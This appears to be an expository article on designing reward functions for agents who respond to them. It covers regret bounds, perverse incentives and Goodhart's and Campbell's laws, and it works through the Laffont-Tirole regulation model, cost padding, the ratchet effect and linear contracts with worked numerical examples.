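# Designing reward functions for an agent who responds to them: metrics, regret and perverse incentives

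## An evaluator sets a reward and an agent responds

A principal–agent relationship exists when one party, the principal, depends on the choices of another, the agent, and can influence those choices only through the terms it offers. Employers have this relationship with their staff, insurers with policyholders, health regulators with hospitals, and AI developers with the systems they train. The principal often cares about something it cannot observe directly, such as good care or honest work, so it rewards something it can observe and lets the agent decide how to act. Researchers who study reward design ask when an agent who pursues such a reward also serves the principal's goal, and how much the principal loses when the agent does not.

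Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, reports the sociologist Peter Blau's observation that staff at an employment office responded with quick, ineffective interviews when they were judged by the number of cases they handled. Suppose the manager of such an office wants job-seekers to find work that lasts. The manager is the principal (or the evaluator, when the manager's main task is measuring) and the interviewer is the agent. The daily count of interviews is a metric, a quantity the principal can observe and use to judge the agent. The reward function, written w, is the rule that turns metrics into pay, a score or a rank. An interviewer who knows the rule and works in whatever way earns the highest reward under it is making a best response.

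The metric and the reward function are separate choices, and the reward function matters even after the principal has settled on a metric. Suppose the principal measures two interviewers by the number of people they interview each day. One interviews eight people every day, and the other interviews four on half the days and ten on the rest. Pay per interview favours the steady interviewer, who averages eight a day against the other's seven, but a bonus for each day with nine or more interviews favours the erratic one.

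### The order of moves

The principal first announces w. The agent then picks a policy, π^w, from Π, the set of policies available to it. The outcomes depend on this policy and partly on chance, and the principal observes only those the metric covers. The principal then gives the agent the reward specified by w.

A policy here is a rule for acting across many cases. *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023), a theoretical study of how regulators score hospitals, defines the agent's policy as a probability of treatment for each kind of patient. Limits such as a budget restrict Π, the set of policies available to the agent. Ross (1973) had already given the standard agency problem a similar structure, in which the agent chooses an act from a feasible set and the payoff is random. Ross's agent maximises expected utility, so it can be risk-averse, while the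 hospital in the later model maximises its expected reward. The hospital also knows the average result of treating, and of not treating, every kind of patient.

The sequence assumes that the principal commits to the rule and that the agent acts after learning how the principal will judge it. An interviewer who suspects that the manager will rewrite the bonus after seeing the figures will respond to that suspicion instead of the rule. If the manager had counted interviews for a year before telling anyone, the count would show how people work when their pay doesn't depend on it, not how they work once they know the rule.

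The manager needs a metric partly because the agent's actions are hidden. A manager who sat in on every interview could pay for the good ones and would not need to count them. Economists call the problem that hidden action creates moral hazard. For example, a driver with full insurance has less reason to take care, so insurers leave part of each loss with the customer. According to the popular account of contract theory on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, moral hazard requires both conflicting interests and imperfect measurement. Full insurance would do no harm if people took equal care with or without it, and an insurer who saw every careless act could refuse to pay for reckless accidents while still covering true ones. A Social Science Space article on the economist Bengt Holmström applies the same reasoning to employment. An employer without perfect oversight can often reward only results,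 instead of rewarding work and punishing shirking directly.

Hidden information is a different problem from hidden action, and *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) is the usual reference for the distinction. The agent knows something that bears on the contract, and the principal could watch everything the agent does without learning it. For example, one interviewer can do a decent interview in twenty minutes, while another needs fifty. A manager setting a quota does not know which kind of interviewer she has, and asking will not help much, since the fast interviewer gains by claiming to be slow. When the agent has such knowledge before the principal sets the contract, economists call the problem adverse selection. An office can easily have both hidden action and hidden information.

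### Three informal warnings

A reward can also go wrong even when nothing is hidden, because the principal rewards the wrong thing. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 management article, gave this mistake its name. An organisation rewards one behaviour while hoping for another, and people do what it rewards, often neglecting everything else. Goodhart's law, in its original wording, is that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control something (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Campbell's law is that the more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the processes it is meant to monitor.

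Goodhart's law and Campbell's law came from different fields. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, wrote about British monetary authorities' unhappy experience with a system they had adopted in 1971. The familiar slogan, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. Campbell wrote about the evaluation of social programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that his law arguably came first.

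Campbell conceded that most of his evidence was anecdotal, but some of it is instructive. Soviet planners had several useful ways to summarize a factory's output, including its money value, its total weight and the number of items. When planners made weight the official goal, factories turned out their heaviest product, such as the largest nails in a nail factory. When the goal was the number of items, they made the smallest nails. The figures had been sound descriptions of factories that were not yet trying to raise them, but such figures are a poor guide to what a factory will do when its standing depends on them.

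We can't tell from the three warnings how large the damage would be or which metrics would remain reliable when an agent optimizes for them. Determining either requires a quantitative measure.

### Regret

Let V(π) be the true value of policy π to the principal, on whatever scale the principal really cares about. Regret is the value of the best feasible policy minus the value of the policy that the reward function induces:

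R(π^w) = max V(π) over all π in Π, minus V(π^w).

Regret is never negative, because π^w is itself in Π. It is zero exactly when the agent's choice is as good for the principal as any feasible choice. Both terms in the formula use V, so the metric affects regret only through the agent's choice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the interviewer can work in three ways and that the bonus rises with the number of interviews.

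| Policy | Lasting placements a month (V) | Interviews a day (metric) |
|---|---|---|
| Long interviews | 10 | 5 |
| Medium interviews | 8 | 7 |
| Short interviews | 3 | 9 |

The interviewer chooses short interviews. The best feasible policy yields 10 placements a month and the induced policy yields 3, so regret is 7 placements a month. The count creates a perverse incentive, which means it gives a higher reward to an action that serves the principal's objective worse. Each row of the table has a higher bonus and a lower V than the row above it.

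The benchmark is the best policy the agent could follow. If a better-staffed office would achieve 15 placements, the missing five do not count as regret, since no bonus scheme could get this interviewer to achieve them. A poor result therefore does not prove that the reward function is bad, because Π may contain nothing better.

Regret depends on the metric only through which policy scores highest. If the scores in the table were 9 for long interviews, 1 for medium and 4 for short, the metric would wrongly rank short interviews above medium ones, but regret would be zero because long interviews would score highest. More worryingly, a metric can rank most policies correctly and still produce large regret. If five policies are worth 10, 9, 8, 7 and 0 to the principal and score 5, 4, 3, 2 and 6, the metric ranks the first four in the right order, but the agent chooses the fifth and regret is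 10, the largest possible. So it isn't enough for an evaluator to check that a metric generally rises with V.

Zero regret that arises by luck can disappear when the available policies change. In the example with scores 9, 1 and 4, suppose a new rule requires the office to see every applicant within a week, which makes long interviews impossible. The interviewer now chooses short interviews, because they score 4 and the remaining alternative scores 1. Regret rises from zero to 5, the gap between 8 and 3, although the metric has not changed. Adding a policy can also raise regret. If, without that rule, the interviewer discovers that nobody checks the log, Π gains a policy of entering forty imaginary interviews a day, which is worth nothing, and regret under the same metric becomes 10. A reward whose expected value is a positive multiple of V does not have this weakness, because an agent who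 maximises it also maximises V, whatever Π contains. Wang and colleagues establish this for one of their hospital metrics.

Several policies can tie for the highest expected reward, so π^w is formally any member of the set of policies that maximise it. Suppose long and short interviews each score 9 and medium ones score 7. The interviewer earns the same bonus for the best policy as for the worst, so regret is either 0 or 7, and the reward function does not determine which. Under a flat salary, every policy ties and regret could take any value in the table. Contract theorists often assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. A cautious evaluator would assume the opposite and use the highest regret among the tied policies. The principal can also break the tie by adding a payment, however small, for each placement that lasts six months, since the interviewer is otherwise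 indifferent.

### How close a metric has to be

An exact match between metric and goal is hard to achieve, but an approximate match still limits regret. Let V̂(π) be the expected reward converted into the units of V by multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant. This conversion does not change the agent's choice as long as the agent cares only about the reward. If V̂(π) is within ε of V(π) for every feasible policy, regret is at most 2ε.

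The proof takes three steps. Write π^V for a best feasible policy by the principal's own standard. Its true value exceeds its measured value by at most ε. Its measured value cannot exceed that of π^w, because the agent chose π^w as the policy with the highest measured value. And the measured value of π^w exceeds its true value by at most ε. In symbols:

V(π^V) ≤ V̂(π^V) + ε ≤ V̂(π^w) + ε ≤ V(π^w) + 2ε.

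Subtracting V(π^w) from both ends leaves regret on the left and 2ε on the right. Wang and colleagues use the same argument as a step toward their results about hospitals that know more than the regulator.

The bound has a factor of two because the metric can both underrate the best policy and overrate a worse one. Consider two policies with true values of 10 and 8.2 and measured values of 9 and 9.2. Each measurement is off by 1, so ε = 1 and the bound is 2. The agent takes the second policy, and regret is 1.8. Regret approaches 2 as the second policy's true value falls toward 8 and its measured value toward 9. At 8 and 9, the two policies tie on the metric, and regret is exactly 2 if the agent picks the second.

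The proof uses the metric's error at only two policies, the one the agent chooses and the one the principal would have chosen. The metric does harm only if it overrates the first relative to the second. A metric that overrates every policy by 3 therefore does no harm, and neither does one that underrates only the bad policies. The condition covers all of Π because nobody knows in advance which policy the agent will choose.

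The bound is almost useless for the employment office. Reading interviews a day directly as placements a month gives errors of 5, 1 and 6, so ε = 6 and the bound is 12, although the worst possible regret in that office is 7. A better conversion squeezes the scores together around 6.5, so that the three policies measure 6.48, 6.50 and 6.52. The metric then barely distinguishes the policies, and the largest error is 3.52, which gives a bound of 7.04, still above 7. In general, the bound is informative only when ε is less than half the distance between the best and worst feasible policies, since regret cannot exceed that distance under any reward function.

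The condition is hard to meet because it must hold for every feasible policy. An evaluator can compare the metric with the goal for the policies that agents follow today, but that comparison would have missed the forty imaginary interviews. A single untried policy that the metric badly overrates is enough to make ε large, and an agent seeking reward has every reason to find it. The Soviet output figures failed in this way.

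### Where the measure comes from

In 1951, Leonard Savage introduced regret to statistical decision theory by measuring how far each act falls short of the best act for the actual state of the world. On this approach, a cautious decision-maker picks the act whose worst shortfall across all possible states is smallest. The economist Charles Manski later applied the idea to treatment choice, in which a planner must decide from imperfect data who should receive a medical or social treatment. Wang and colleagues take their measure of welfare from Manski's work and their use of regret from policy learning, the branch of statistics that grew out of such problems.

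Regret has a different meaning when an agent responds to a reward. Savage's decision-maker and Manski's planner choose the act themselves, and they fall short because they do not know enough. A principal sets the reward but does not choose the policy. The interviewer in the example knows that long interviews place more people, yet regret is still 7 placements. Giving the interviewer better data would not reduce that regret, but changing w would.

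Regret has a second meaning, common in machine learning, for a learner that makes a choice in each of many rounds. It is the total by which the learner trails a fixed benchmark, typically the best single choice in hindsight. Researchers study how fast this total grows. If it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. R(π^w) measures the loss from one reward function once the agent has responded, and that loss does not shrink as rounds repeat. A manager who leaves the interview bonus in place for a year loses 7 placements every month, 84 in all. The cumulative meaning becomes relevant when the principal is learning which contract to offer over repeated rounds.

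### Pay and effort

Regret does not count what the principal pays. A manager who pays £10 for each lasting placement and one who pays £1,000 may both get long interviews and so have zero regret, even though the first spends £100 a month and the second £10,000. This omission hardly matters for a regulator who only publishes scores, because a score costs almost nothing to award, but the payment may be the main concern for an employer or a government buying a service.

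Regret also leaves out the agent's own effort, unless V includes it. Suppose long interviews take effort equivalent to 4 placements from the interviewer, medium ones 1, and short ones none. Subtracting that effort makes the three policies worth 6, 7 and 3. Medium interviews are now the best feasible policy, and a reward that induces long ones has a regret of 1, compared with 0 under the manager's narrower V. Whether to include the interviewer's effort in V is a judgement about whose welfare counts, and it has to be made before regret can be calculated.

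The 2ε bound relied on the agent making the same choice when its reward is rescaled, but rescaling can change that choice when the agent has costs. An interviewer who earns the equivalent of one placement for each lasting placement nets 6, 7 and 3 from the three policies and picks medium interviews. If the rate doubles, the net figures are 16, 15 and 6, and the interviewer switches to long ones. The metric is V itself in both cases, and only the size of the reward differs. Wang and colleagues leave the agent's costs out of their model and put all budget limits into Π, which isolates the incentives that come from the metric. They acknowledge that in practice the fees a hospital earns or forgoes for each treatment would also influence its choices.

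## The Laffont–Tirole model of paying a firm on its observed costs

A government that buys a service with tax money has to care about the supplier's pay and effort, and regret can leave out both. Suppose it hires a private firm to lay a water main. The firm's accounts show what the work cost, but not whether a high cost came from difficult ground or careless managers. If the government repays every cost, the managers have little reason to economise. If it pays a fixed price high enough for a firm on difficult ground, a firm on easy ground makes a large profit at the taxpayer's expense. *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (Laffont and Tirole, 1986) works out the best compromise between repaying costs and paying a fixed price.

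Earlier economists had solved parts of the problem. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the scientific background to Tirole's Nobel Prize, David Baron and Roger Myerson had derived the best scheme for a firm that privately knows its costs but cannot change them. David Sappington had let the firm lower its costs through hidden effort but restricted the regulator to linear contracts. Laffont and Tirole kept the hidden effort and allowed any payment rule.

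### Costs, effort and public money

The firm's observed cost is

C = β − e.

Here β is the firm's innate cost, what the project would cost if the managers made no effort to save money. Economists call β the firm's type, and a low β means an efficient firm. The variable e is the amount by which the managers' effort reduces the project's cost. The managers bear a disutility ψ(e) from this effort, which rises at an increasing rate as e grows. The firm knows β before it signs the contract and chooses e afterwards. The regulator sees only C, so it faces adverse selection over β and moral hazard over e.

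By convention the regulator reimburses C and adds a net transfer t, which may depend on C. The reward function is therefore w(C) = C + t(C), and the firm gains U = t − ψ(e). The firm can refuse the contract, so U cannot be negative.

Raising a pound of tax costs society more than a pound, because taxes discourage work and trade. Write that cost as 1 + λ. If the project is worth S to the public, social welfare is S − (1 + λ)(C + t) + U. Replacing t with U + ψ(e) gives

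S − (1 + λ)(β − e + ψ(e)) − λU.

The middle term is the full cost of the project, including effort, and the last term is the social cost of leaving money with the firm. If λ were zero, the regulator would not mind leaving money with the firm and could pay a generous fixed price. Caillaud, Guesnerie and colleagues (1987), in *Government Intervention in Production and Incentives Theory*, point out that giving less weight to the firm's profit than to consumers' welfare leads to broadly the same results. They also concede that neither version has a clear justification in a model of the whole economy.

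If the regulator knew β, it would leave the firm no gain and choose the effort that minimises β − e + ψ(e). That effort satisfies

ψ'(e) = 1,

so the managers work until saving one more pound costs them a pound's worth of trouble. With ψ(e) = e²/2, the best effort is 1 and the transfer that just compensates for it is 0.5.

### Two possible firms

In this invented example, money is in millions of pounds. The firm's β is equally likely to be 2 or 2.5, and λ = 0.25. A regulator who knew β would ask for a cost of 1 from the efficient firm (β = 2) and 1.5 from the inefficient one (β = 2.5), and would pay a transfer of 0.5 in both cases.

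Now suppose the regulator can't tell the two firms apart and offers both deals. The efficient firm can take the deal meant for the inefficient one and reach a cost of 1.5 with effort of only 0.5. Its managers bear a disutility of 0.125 and it collects the transfer of 0.5, which leaves a gain of 0.375. This gain is an information rent, a payment above cost that the firm earns because the regulator doesn't know its type. The inefficient firm can't gain by taking the efficient firm's deal, because reaching a cost of 1 would take effort of 1.5, with a disutility of 1.125.

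The regulator could accept this and raise the efficient firm's transfer to 0.875, so that it has no reason to pose. Both firms would then exert effort 1. But the size of the rent depends on how hard the *inefficient* firm has to work. If that firm exerts effort e, the efficient one can match its cost with effort e − 0.5, and so has to be left a rent of

ψ(e) − ψ(e − 0.5) = 0.5e − 0.125.

Asking the inefficient firm for slightly less effort lowers this rent. Near e = 1 it also does almost no harm, because the effort that saves the last pound burdens the firm by nearly a pound. The regulator should keep reducing the effort it asks for until the two effects balance. The two types are equally likely, so their probabilities cancel and the condition is (1 + λ)(1 − e) = 0.5λ, or 1.25(1 − e) = 0.125, which gives e = 0.9.

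| | Efficient firm (β = 2) | Inefficient firm (β = 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 0.9 |
| Observed cost | 1 | 1.6 |
| Disutility of effort | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| Net transfer | 0.825 | 0.405 |
| Rent | 0.325 | 0 |

The efficient firm's rent falls from 0.375 to 0.325, while the full cost of the project at the inefficient firm rises by 0.005. Valued at the regulator's prices, society loses 0.00625 if the firm is inefficient and gains 0.0125 if it is efficient. Cutting effort further, to 0.8, would leave no net gain, since the loss and the gain would both be 0.025.

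Changing the efficient firm's effort brings no similar gain. The inefficient firm would lose 0.3 by taking the efficient firm's deal, so making that deal less attractive reduces neither firm's rent, and any effort other than 1 is wasteful. Economists call this "no distortion at the top". In *The Theory of Incentives I*, Laffont and Martimort (2001) find the same pattern when the principal chooses how much to buy, with only the inefficient type's output falling below the efficient level.

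Suppose V counts only the cost of the project and the managers' effort. Regret is zero if both firms exert effort of 1, while the scheme in the table has a regret of 0.005 whenever the firm is inefficient. The regulator could achieve zero regret but is right not to, because the rent would cost more than the regret does. For the same reason, unnecessarily high costs at a regulated firm don't prove that the regulation is badly designed, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes.

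### A whole range of firms

Real regulators rarely face just two possibilities. Let β lie anywhere between a lowest and a highest value, with F(β) the probability that the firm's innate cost is β or less and f(β) the density at β. A firm that is slightly more efficient than another can match its cost with slightly less effort, so the rent has to rise at the rate ψ'(e) as β falls. The least efficient firm earns no rent, and every other firm earns the sum of these small steps between its own type and the worst one. Maximising expected welfare then gives

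ψ'(e) = 1 − [λ/(1 + λ)] × [F(β)/f(β)] × ψ''(e).

The two-firm trade-off applies at every β. More effort from firms of type β saves money only at those firms, whose density is f(β), but it raises the rent of every more efficient firm, and the share of such firms is F(β). No firm is more efficient than those with the lowest β, so F is zero there and effort is at its full-information level. Laffont and Tirole assume that F/f never falls as β rises, which is true of many common distributions. Under that assumption, less efficient firms exert less effort.

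If β is uniform between 2 and 2.5, F/f is β − 2, and the formula becomes e = 1 − 0.2(β − 2). Effort falls from 1 for the best firm (β = 2) to 0.9 for the worst (β = 2.5).

### Letting the firm choose its contract

The deals in the two-firm example name an exact cost, and a burst pipe could push an honest firm off its target. Laffont and Tirole found a sturdier way to reach the optimum. The firm announces the cost it expects, Cᵃ, and the regulator pays

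w(C) = a + b(C − Cᵃ),

where a is a lump sum and b is the share of any overrun that the regulator covers. If the cost comes in below the announcement, the regulator takes back the same share of the saving. Both a and b depend on the announced cost and not on the actual one, so each announcement selects one straight-line contract from a menu. A firm that bears 1 − b of each extra pound works until ψ'(e) = 1 − b. The fraction 1 − b is the power of the contract. At b = 0 the contract is a fixed price with full power, and at b = 1 it is a cost-plus contract, under which the managers make no effort at all. Random cost shocks don't upset the scheme as long as both sides are risk-neutral, because they average out.

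Here are three contracts from the optimal menu for the uniform example, with what each of three firms would keep after costs and effort.

| Contract | Firm with β = 2 | Firm with β = 2.25 | Firm with β = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed price of 1.975 | **0.475** | 0.225 | −0.025 |
| 1.9825, plus 5% of any overrun above 1.3 | 0.469 | **0.231** | −0.006 |
| 2.005, plus 10% of any overrun above 1.6 | 0.450 | 0.225 | **0** |

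Each firm does best with the contract meant for it. The third contract has the largest lump sum, but under it the best firm would finish at a cost of 1.1 and hand back a tenth of the 0.5 it had saved against the announced 1.6. That firm prefers the fixed-price contract, which pays slightly less but lets it keep all of its savings. The worst firm would lose money on the fixed price, so it prefers a contract that insures it against a high bill. The regulator therefore learns β from the firm's choice, without asking a question the firm would want to answer falsely.

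With these numbers, the menu is only slightly better than a single fixed price of 2, which every firm would accept. Expected welfare under the fixed price is about 0.002 lower, or some £2,000 on a project costing more than £1 million. The menu is worth more when the regulator is less certain about β or when public money is more expensive. Anything that reduces the uncertainty, such as an auction for the contract or a comparison with similar firms, moves the best contract closer to a fixed price.

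### Two contracts instead of a menu

A full menu is hard for a regulator to use, because the regulator has to know the distribution of types and explain a schedule of lump sums and shares. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation*, reduced the menu to two items, a fixed price and full cost reimbursement. If types are uniformly distributed and the disutility of effort is quadratic, this two-item menu always achieves at least three quarters of what the optimal menu saves the buyer compared with offering only cost reimbursement.

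Rogerson's buyer wants to minimise its expected payment, which amounts to a very large λ. The worst case occurs, for example, when β is uniform between 2 and 3, with ψ(e) = e²/2 as before. The best fixed price is then 2. Firms with β below 2.5 accept it, and the rest choose reimbursement and exert no effort. The buyer pays each accepting firm 2 instead of β, saving 0.25 on average. Half of the firms accept, so the expected saving is 0.125, exactly three quarters of the one sixth that the optimal menu saves. If β runs only from 2 to 2.5, offering the fixed price alongside reimbursement achieves 86% of the optimal menu's saving.

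How well Rogerson's pair performs depends heavily on the distribution of types. Chu and Sappington, in *Simple Cost Sharing Contracts*, find that it performs even better when low innate costs are common, but can secure less than 20% of the gain when the range is wide and high innate costs are likely. A fixed price has to be generous to attract high-cost firms, and any low-cost firm that accepts it keeps the difference between the price and its costs. They propose replacing the fixed price with one cost-sharing contract while keeping reimbursement as the other option. That pair secures more than 73% of the gain for every distribution in the family they study, and about 80% in the case where Rogerson's pair fell below 20%. An and Zhang (2018), in *Simple menus of cost-based contracts with monotone optimal effort*, find that Rogerson's pair can also do very poorly if the best effort rises with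 innate cost and the pair induces only some types to exert any.

Even so, a real agency can offer two contracts, and some US regulators have let firms choose between price caps and cost reimbursement.

### Not knowing what effort costs the firm

The calculations so far require the regulator to know ψ, the managers' disutility of effort, which an outsider is unlikely to know precisely. A regulator who has only used cost-plus contracts has seen firms' innate costs but has no evidence about ψ, because those contracts induce no effort. Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, studies a regulator who does not know ψ and wants to minimise the expected payment in the worst case. Offering the firm a choice between a fixed price and cost reimbursement achieves this. Other schemes sometimes do equally well in the worst case, but none is at least as cheap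 for every possible ψ and cheaper for some. This result is a better defence of Rogerson's pair than its simplicity, although a regulator with a fair idea of ψ would find the worst case too pessimistic a guide.

In *Payoff Implications of Incentive Contracting*, Garrett (2020) considers an analyst who must advise on whether to introduce incentives. The analyst knows the distribution of innate costs but not ψ, and expects the buyer to learn ψ before writing the contract. If innate costs are uniformly distributed, the buyer gets at least half of the efficiency gain, so if the firm earns a large rent, the buyer has gained at least as much. The example with β between 2 and 3 meets this bound exactly, since the buyer's saving and the firm's expected rent are both one sixth under the optimal menu. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025) also drop the assumption that the distribution of costs is known,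 and show that a buyer who gives the seller a constant fraction of the buyer's own utility is still guaranteed a share of the efficient surplus.

### Padded costs

Laffont and Tirole's model assumes that the regulator observes true costs, but real firms can inflate their costs with generous salaries, corporate advertising or equipment that belongs to another project. In 1989 the US government recovered $200 million from the defence contractor Sundstrand, after a court found that the company had mixed commercial costs with government ones. A 1984 Pentagon audit found inflated charges for spare parts and tools in over a third of cases, although the excess came to only 6% of the equipment's value.

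Cost sharing encourages padding. A firm with 10% of its overruns covered pays only 90p for each padded pound, so it will buy anything its managers value at more than that. Under a fixed price it pays the whole pound and has no reason to pad. Bougheas and Worrall (2001), in *Cost Padding in Regulated Monopolies*, derive the best contract for a regulator who sees the total but can't separate true costs from padding. This contract allows some padding, and high-cost firms pad more than low-cost ones. A fixed price for every firm would end padding but leave efficient firms with larger rents, so the regulator prefers to accept some waste. Bougheas and Worrall conclude that padding is not in itself evidence that a firm has breached its contract, if the contract allowed for it.

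The obvious response to padding is to audit firms. In their model, the regulator can pay to uncover the padding itself. It audits the high-cost firms, which then stop padding, and only the low-cost firms pad. Laffont and Tirole's 1993 book treats audits more optimistically, as a free but imperfect signal of how much a firm has padded.

### The ratchet effect

The scheme also relies on the regulator not using what it learns from the firm's choice. A firm that picks the fixed price reveals that its β is low, and the regulator will want to use that information when it renews the contract. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) studies a two-period model in which the regulator cannot commit in the first period to a contract for the second, and the firm can quit at any time.

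Suppose the firm in the two-firm example values both periods equally. The efficient firm earns 0.325 in the first period whether it reveals itself or poses as inefficient. If it reveals itself, it earns nothing in the second period, because the regulator then knows β and pays only for effort. If it poses as inefficient, the regulator concludes that β is 2.5 and asks for a cost of 1.5 in return for a transfer of 0.5, which earns the firm another 0.375. The regulator must therefore pay it 0.375 more in the first period to reveal itself. But that raises the efficient firm's transfer to 1.2, and the inefficient firm can now pose as efficient, bear a disutility of 1.125, keep 0.075 and quit before the second period.

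With two types, the regulator can still separate them by pushing their first-period costs further apart. Laffont and Tirole's proof compares what each type gains by posing as the other. With quadratic disutility, this comparison implies that the two observed costs must differ by at least 0.75, against 0.6 in the one-period optimum. Closer types need a gap at least as large, because the second-period rent from posing shrinks only in proportion to the difference between them. With 101 types spread between 2 and 2.5, the observed costs would have to span at least 75, on a project that costs between 1 and 2. With a continuum of types, Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period scheme makes every type reveal itself. When the range of types is small, the best scheme leaves a large share of them indistinguishable.

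A regulator that could commit itself for both periods would solve the problem by offering the one-period menu twice and ignoring what it learned from the first choice. Few regulators can do this, because one administration can't bind the next. Employers have the same difficulty with piece rates. Laffont and Tirole repeat a colleague's report that Levi's garment workers hid inventories to avoid looking too productive.

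### French buses and other evidence

Some evidence from American telephone companies fits the model. Companies under price caps, which are high-powered contracts, have on average charged lower rates and reported higher profits than companies whose prices follow their costs. This is only weak support, because in the model efficient firms choose price caps, and such firms would do better under any contract.

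*Incentive regulatory policies* (Gagnepain and Ivaldi, 2002) studies firms that mostly had not chosen their contracts. It covers 59 French urban transport networks between 1985 and 1993, all in areas with more than 100,000 inhabitants, excluding Paris, Lyon and Marseille. In each network, one operator worked for a local authority under either a fixed-price or a cost-plus contract. Operating costs averaged twice the fare revenue, so the subsidies were large, and the operators knew far more than the authorities about fuel use, traffic and how many buses a route needed.

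The contract types were mostly inherited from earlier decades. Nearly all contracts were cost-plus in the 1970s, when authorities were keen to finance universal service. The share fell to about 60% in the 1980s, as rising costs pushed authorities towards fixed prices. By 1995, 25% of networks had cost-plus contracts and 62% had fixed-price ones. During the study period authorities renewed contracts automatically, no network replaced its operator, and 1.1% of arrangements changed type. Gagnepain and Ivaldi therefore treated the contract type as given. They checked this assumption and found no significant difference in estimated inefficiency between operators under the two types. If operators had chosen from a working menu of contracts, the efficient ones would have chosen fixed prices.

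They then estimated a cost function in which each operator has a hidden efficiency level and chooses its effort in response to its contract. A statistical test favoured this version over a standard cost function with neither feature. They used the estimates to calculate the optimal contracts for each network and compared welfare under those with welfare under the actual ones. Cost-plus contracts produced lower welfare than any version of the optimal contract, including the one for a regulator who knows only the distribution of efficiency levels. Welfare under fixed-price contracts fell between the optimum for that regulator and the optimum for a fully informed one.

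The result for fixed prices is surprising, because no contract designed without knowledge of β should beat the best such menu. Gagnepain and Ivaldi conjecture that authorities who use fixed prices need to be better informed. An authority that knows roughly what its network ought to cost can set a tight price and leave the operator little rent, while one that doesn't know would do better to offer a menu. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences interprets the estimates as showing that even offering every operator Rogerson's pair of contracts would have raised welfare significantly.

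## Paying the agent a share of the principal's objective

A firm on a fixed price works efficiently because it keeps every pound it saves. The same applies to any goal that the parties can measure in money and write into a contract. Suppose a retail chain hires a manager for one of its shops and cares only about the shop's profit, y. If the manager pays the chain a fixed fee s and keeps the whole profit, the reward function is w(y) = y − s. The manager also bears the cost of effort, c, so they choose the effort that maximises E[y] − c, the total surplus. The fee doesn't affect this choice because it is the same whatever the manager does. Economists call this arrangement selling the firm to the agent.

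*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) has an example that fits the shop. The profit is 0 with no effort. With moderate effort it is 1 or 7 with equal probability, and full effort raises the probability of 7 to five in six.

| Effort | Expected profit | Cost to the manager | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 1 | 3 |
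| Full | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A manager who pays a fee of 4 does best by making full effort and breaks even on average. The chain collects the entire surplus, and regret is zero if V counts both the profit and the effort.

Suppose the chain instead pays the manager a share α of the profit. The manager maximises αE[y] − c and, like a firm that shares its savings with the regulator, has less reason to work hard. Moving from moderate to full effort costs the manager 1 and raises expected profit by 2, so the manager does it only if α is at least a half. Moderate effort requires a share of at least a quarter. The chain keeps 3 either way (three quarters of 4 or half of 6), so it gains nothing by paying for full effort, even though full effort creates more surplus.

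Risk is one reason few employers sell jobs to their staff. A manager who has paid a fee of 4 for the shop and makes full effort gains 1 with probability 5/6 and loses 5 with probability 1/6. A risk-averse manager would demand a lower fee, and a chain with many shops can bear the risk more easily. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) assumes a risk-averse agent because the principal can avoid moral hazard altogether if the agent is risk-neutral.

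The manager may also be unable to pay. If the profit is 1, the manager owes the chain 3 more than the shop has earned. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, note that a salesperson does not usually buy the company from its owner. They assume limited liability, meaning that money flows only from the principal to the agent.

Selling also requires a contract based on a measure of everything the principal wants. An employment office can't transfer the value of a lasting job to an interviewer, because nobody pays the office that sum. If it instead sold the interviewer the right to a fee for each interview, the interviewer would have a full-powered incentive to pursue the wrong goal.

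### When the agent has options the principal does not know about

An agent who cannot pay a fee can still receive a share. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) gives a reason to prefer a share to any other payment rule. In its model, the principal knows some of the agent's possible actions but suspects that there are others, and has no idea how likely they are. The principal judges a contract by the lowest expected profit it could yield across every set of actions that includes the known ones. Both sides are risk-neutral, and the agent has limited liability.

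Suppose the principal knows of one action, which yields an expected output of 10 and costs the agent 2. Under a share α, this action is worth 10α − 2 to the agent. The agent may have something better to do, but it will only choose an action that is worth at least as much. Its expected pay is then also at least 10α − 2, because no action has a negative cost. For every α the principal pays out, it keeps 1 − α, so its own expected profit is at least

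[(1 − α)/α] × (10α − 2) = (1 − α)(10 − 2/α).

Raising α increases the output the principal can count on but reduces the fraction it keeps. The guarantee is zero at α = 0.2, where the agent's share from the known action only just covers its cost, and at α = 1. It is largest at α = √(2/10) ≈ 0.447, where the principal gets at least about 3.06, whatever else the agent can do. The principal can't count on more than this, because an agent who discovers how to produce slightly over 5.53 on average at no cost will prefer that to the known action, leaving the principal with about 3.06. If the agent could pay a fee, the principal could guarantee itself 8 by selling the agent the activity for that price.

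The guarantee relies on the two sides' gains staying in a fixed ratio, so the agent can't raise its own pay without raising the principal's profit. A bonus doesn't keep that ratio fixed. Suppose the known action produces 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, and the principal pays a bonus of 9 whenever output reaches 10. The known action gives the agent 4.5 on average, or 2.5 after costs, and leaves the principal 5.5, about the same as under the best share. But the agent may also have a costless action that yields exactly 10 with probability 0.28 and nothing otherwise. The agent prefers this action because it pays 2.52 on average, but it leaves the principal only 0.28.

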